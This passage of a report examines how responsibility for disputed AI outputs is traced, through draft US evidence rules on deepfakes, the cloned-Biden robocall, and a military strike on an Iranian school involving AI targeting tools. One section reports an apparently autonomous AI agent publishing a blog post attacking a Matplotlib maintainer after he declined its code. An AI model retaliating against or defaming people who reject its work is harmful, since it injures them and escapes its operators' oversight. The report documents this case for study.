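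The committee has not proposed the draft for adoption because it has found few cases in which courts had to deal with possible deepfakes, but it is keeping the text ready in case they need it. In a survey of federal judges, only fifteen said they had dealt with one. Testimony in a hearing packet from U.S. Courts (2026) cites a November 2025 memorandum that found no reported case about a deepfake offered as evidence. Kolakowski had dismissed Mendones two months earlier. The federal rules would not have applied in her state court. She also became suspicious on her own, whereas the draft assumes that the other side will object.

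Requiring evidence from the objector also guards against the liar's dividend. Tesla's lawyers once argued that a court should not rely on recorded remarks by Elon Musk about self-driving cars, since the recordings could be deepfakes. Under the draft, that possibility alone would not be enough. Furman adds that judges can already stop lawyers from encouraging general distrust. In United States v. Peterson (2019), an appeals court approved a judge's refusal to let a defendant demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message, because the defendant had not connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In Lee v. City of Troy (2021), a defence lawyer told the jury without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The court set aside the judgment that the defendant had won.

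A second proposal, Rule 707, also not in force, concerns evidence that everyone agrees a machine produced, such as a program's finding that two works of art are similar. An expert witness who relies on such a program already has to show that the method is reliable, but a party might avoid that test by submitting the program's output without an expert. The National Law Review reports that the public could comment on the first version until 16 February 2026. Critics thought that its term "machine-generated" was too broad. In May the committee rewrote the rule to cover AI and to require an expert in all but exceptional cases, then postponed it so that technical specialists could comment at its autumn meeting.

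Rule 707 would probably cover a watermark check offered in evidence without an expert. If the golf-course photographs came before a court, one side might offer the "93% real" score and the other the watermark match, and each would have to show that its detector works on pictures like these. Under the draft notes, judges should consider whether anyone independent of the developer has tested the system and whether the other side can examine it. Independent testing and examination would be difficult for a text watermark from Anthropic or OpenAI, because only approved organisations can use those detectors and the keys are secret. The company's engineers could testify, but the other side could hardly check their answers.

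Since August 2025, Louisiana has required lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before offering it. This puts the check earlier in the chain, but the rule would not have covered the videos in Mendones, where the plaintiffs represented themselves.

### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in a voice like Joe Biden's. The voice used his phrase "What a bunch of malarkey" and suggested that they not vote in the primary. Biden's spokespeople immediately said it was not him. The dispute was about whose tool had made the voice and who should be held responsible for the call.

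Pindrop, a company that detects fake voices, analysed the audio within days and concluded with more than 99% confidence that it came from software by the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. ElevenLabs' own detector put the likelihood at 84% when the magazine Wired tried it. ElevenLabs suspended an account. This evidence pointed to a tool and, for the company, to a customer, but it was not how the public learned who was behind the call. Investigators traced the calls through the phone companies that had carried them, and in February a magician told NBC News that he had made the audio for Steve Kramer, a political consultant, who then admitted it.

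The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided that Kramer had initiated the calls, although he neither made the audio nor dialled a number. Its test is whether a person was so involved in placing a call that they can be said to have initiated it. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, Kramer wrote the script, hired the magician, chose the phone number that recipients would see, and directed another company to send the calls to a carrier, Lingo Telecom. The number he chose belonged to a prominent local political operative who had nothing to do with the scheme.

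The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) imposed a $6 million penalty on Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids displaying a false number to cause harm. The order describes the message as a deepfake, but the violation was displaying the false number. Kramer could have received the same penalty if a human impressionist had recorded the message.

The case involved a signed record, the digital signature that US phone companies attach to calls along with a rating of how sure they are that the caller is entitled to use the number shown. Lingo gave these calls the highest rating. As with a C2PA manifest, a valid signature proved only who had vouched for the information, which in this case was false. The signature still helped regulators because it recorded which company had failed to check. WBUR (2024) reports that Lingo agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC had first sought.

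New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him of every charge in June 2025, although he admitted orchestrating the message (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). Kramer argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned the primary, and that Biden was not a declared candidate in it. He also said he had wanted to warn people about AI. Better tracing could not have changed the verdict, because by then nobody disputed who had made the calls.

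### An AI agent and its anonymous operator

The blog post that attacked Scott Shambaugh, the Matplotlib maintainer, appeared to come from an AI agent, but people wondered whether a person had written or ordered it. In most of these cases, people instead wondered whether an AI had produced something that appeared to come from a person.

An account called crabby-rathbun had offered a small performance improvement for a task the project had labelled as suitable for beginners. Shambaugh turned it down because the project wanted human contributors for such tasks. The post accused him of prejudice. Willison (2026) thought the agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act through online accounts without constant supervision.

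404 Media was more cautious and wrote of an "alleged" AI agent. It pointed to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where people posing as agents had produced much of the most striking "AI" activity. Shambaugh found from the account's public record that it had worked day and night for more than two days and posted the attack partway through. A person would struggle to keep that up, so the record is good evidence that software ran the account, but weaker evidence that nobody suggested the post.

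In mid-February an anonymous person came forward as the operator. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. He said he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before it appeared, and he apologised. He also published the instructions that set the agent's personality, which told it to hold strong opinions and not to back down when challenged. If his account is true, he did not order the attack but created an agent that was more likely to make one.

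An investigator could not have checked that account with any mark on the output. A text watermark might have shown that a model worded the post, but the operator had switched between several companies' models, so the investigator would have had to try several detectors. A match would have looked the same whether the agent chose its target or the operator typed a request. The investigator could have distinguished the two only from the agent's logs, which the operator controlled. He remained anonymous, and no court or regulator has held anyone responsible.

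The technology site Ars Technica withdrew its article about the dispute because the article contained a second false output, quotations that AI had invented and the article attributed to Shambaugh. This time he knew whom to contact, and the site could correct the record under its own name.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The parties disagree about whether any AI output contributed to the strike. The Decoder reports that about 120 children died, citing an investigation reported by the Los Angeles Times. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations said that the strike killed at least 175 people, most of them young children, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*.

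Who fired the missile that hit the Iranian school was disputed at first. Trump blamed Iran, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary US military investigation had found the United States responsible. US forces were attacking a neighbouring base that had once included the school building. Officers at US Central Command had worked out the target's coordinates from outdated data that the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied.

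The military used Palantir's Maven Smart System during the campaign. According to Air Force Times, Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, classifies targets and recommends weapons. The newspaper also says that Maven has Anthropic's Claude built in. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials told reporters the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets. Admiral Brad Cooper said that AI tools had helped to pick targets but that humans approved the strike, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*.

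Accounts differ on Claude's role. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that the military was using Claude extensively but that Claude did not draw up target lists. In June The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and had said that a human makes the final decision. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* describes an analysis that found no decisive role for a chatbot and put more weight on old data and the process leading from target to attack.

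Other accounts blame people, though for different failures. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who said that humans were at fault, and adds that reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt that the site was military. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three people who told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The warnings were in the Pentagon's software for developing targets. In the Los Angeles Times account, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the analyst's note never reached the people who needed it because the systems did not exchange data.

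If the coordinates came from an old database and an officer entered them, the strike could have happened without AI. AI could still have contributed indirectly, because a system that produces hundreds of targets a day leaves people less time to check each one, even if every output matches its source data. To test this, an investigator would need to know when the school was added to the target list, what Maven recommended, what warnings it displayed and how long anyone spent on the approval. The Pentagon holds those records, and Newsweek reported that it had not released its findings by 26 November.

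A mark on the output would not help settle this case, because nobody doubts that Maven was in use. In *Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch argues that relying on outdated intelligence breached the duty to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, which applies whatever tools an army uses. It calls for reform and accountability. Democrats in Congress have demanded answers about the strike and AI's role in it. So far, no public finding holds a named officer or company responsible.

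### Why well-known cases are a poor sample

People hear about a disputed output when it involves somebody famous, causes serious harm or is clearly resolved. The origin is probably easier to trace in resolved cases than in most others. In Pikesville, police could search network records and email accounts, and in New Hampshire the maker and the organiser both confessed. A dispute without such records or confessions may never become news.

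Reported successes of watermarks are selected in the same way. Suppose 1,000 fake images circulate and half of them have a watermark. Fact-checkers expose 90% of the marked images but only 30% of the others, because those take longer to investigate. Of the 600 findings they publish, 450 (75%) mention a watermark. A reader would overestimate how many fakes have one and would not see the 400 that nobody exposed.

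Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated falsehoods make up nearly a quarter of everything the organisation checks. What it checks depends on what people report and what its staff consider important, so the figure doesn't measure AI's share of all false content. Full Fact also asks how many of these items cause harm.

The survey of judges could undercount deepfakes for a related reason. A judge can report a deepfake only if someone noticed it, and a successful fake looks like ordinary evidence. The real number could also be small, since forging evidence is a crime and the other side has an incentive to look for flaws. Disputes in workplaces, schools and families are even harder to count. An employee who loses a job over a cloned voicemail may have no way to make the phone company or the maker of the voice software hand over its records.
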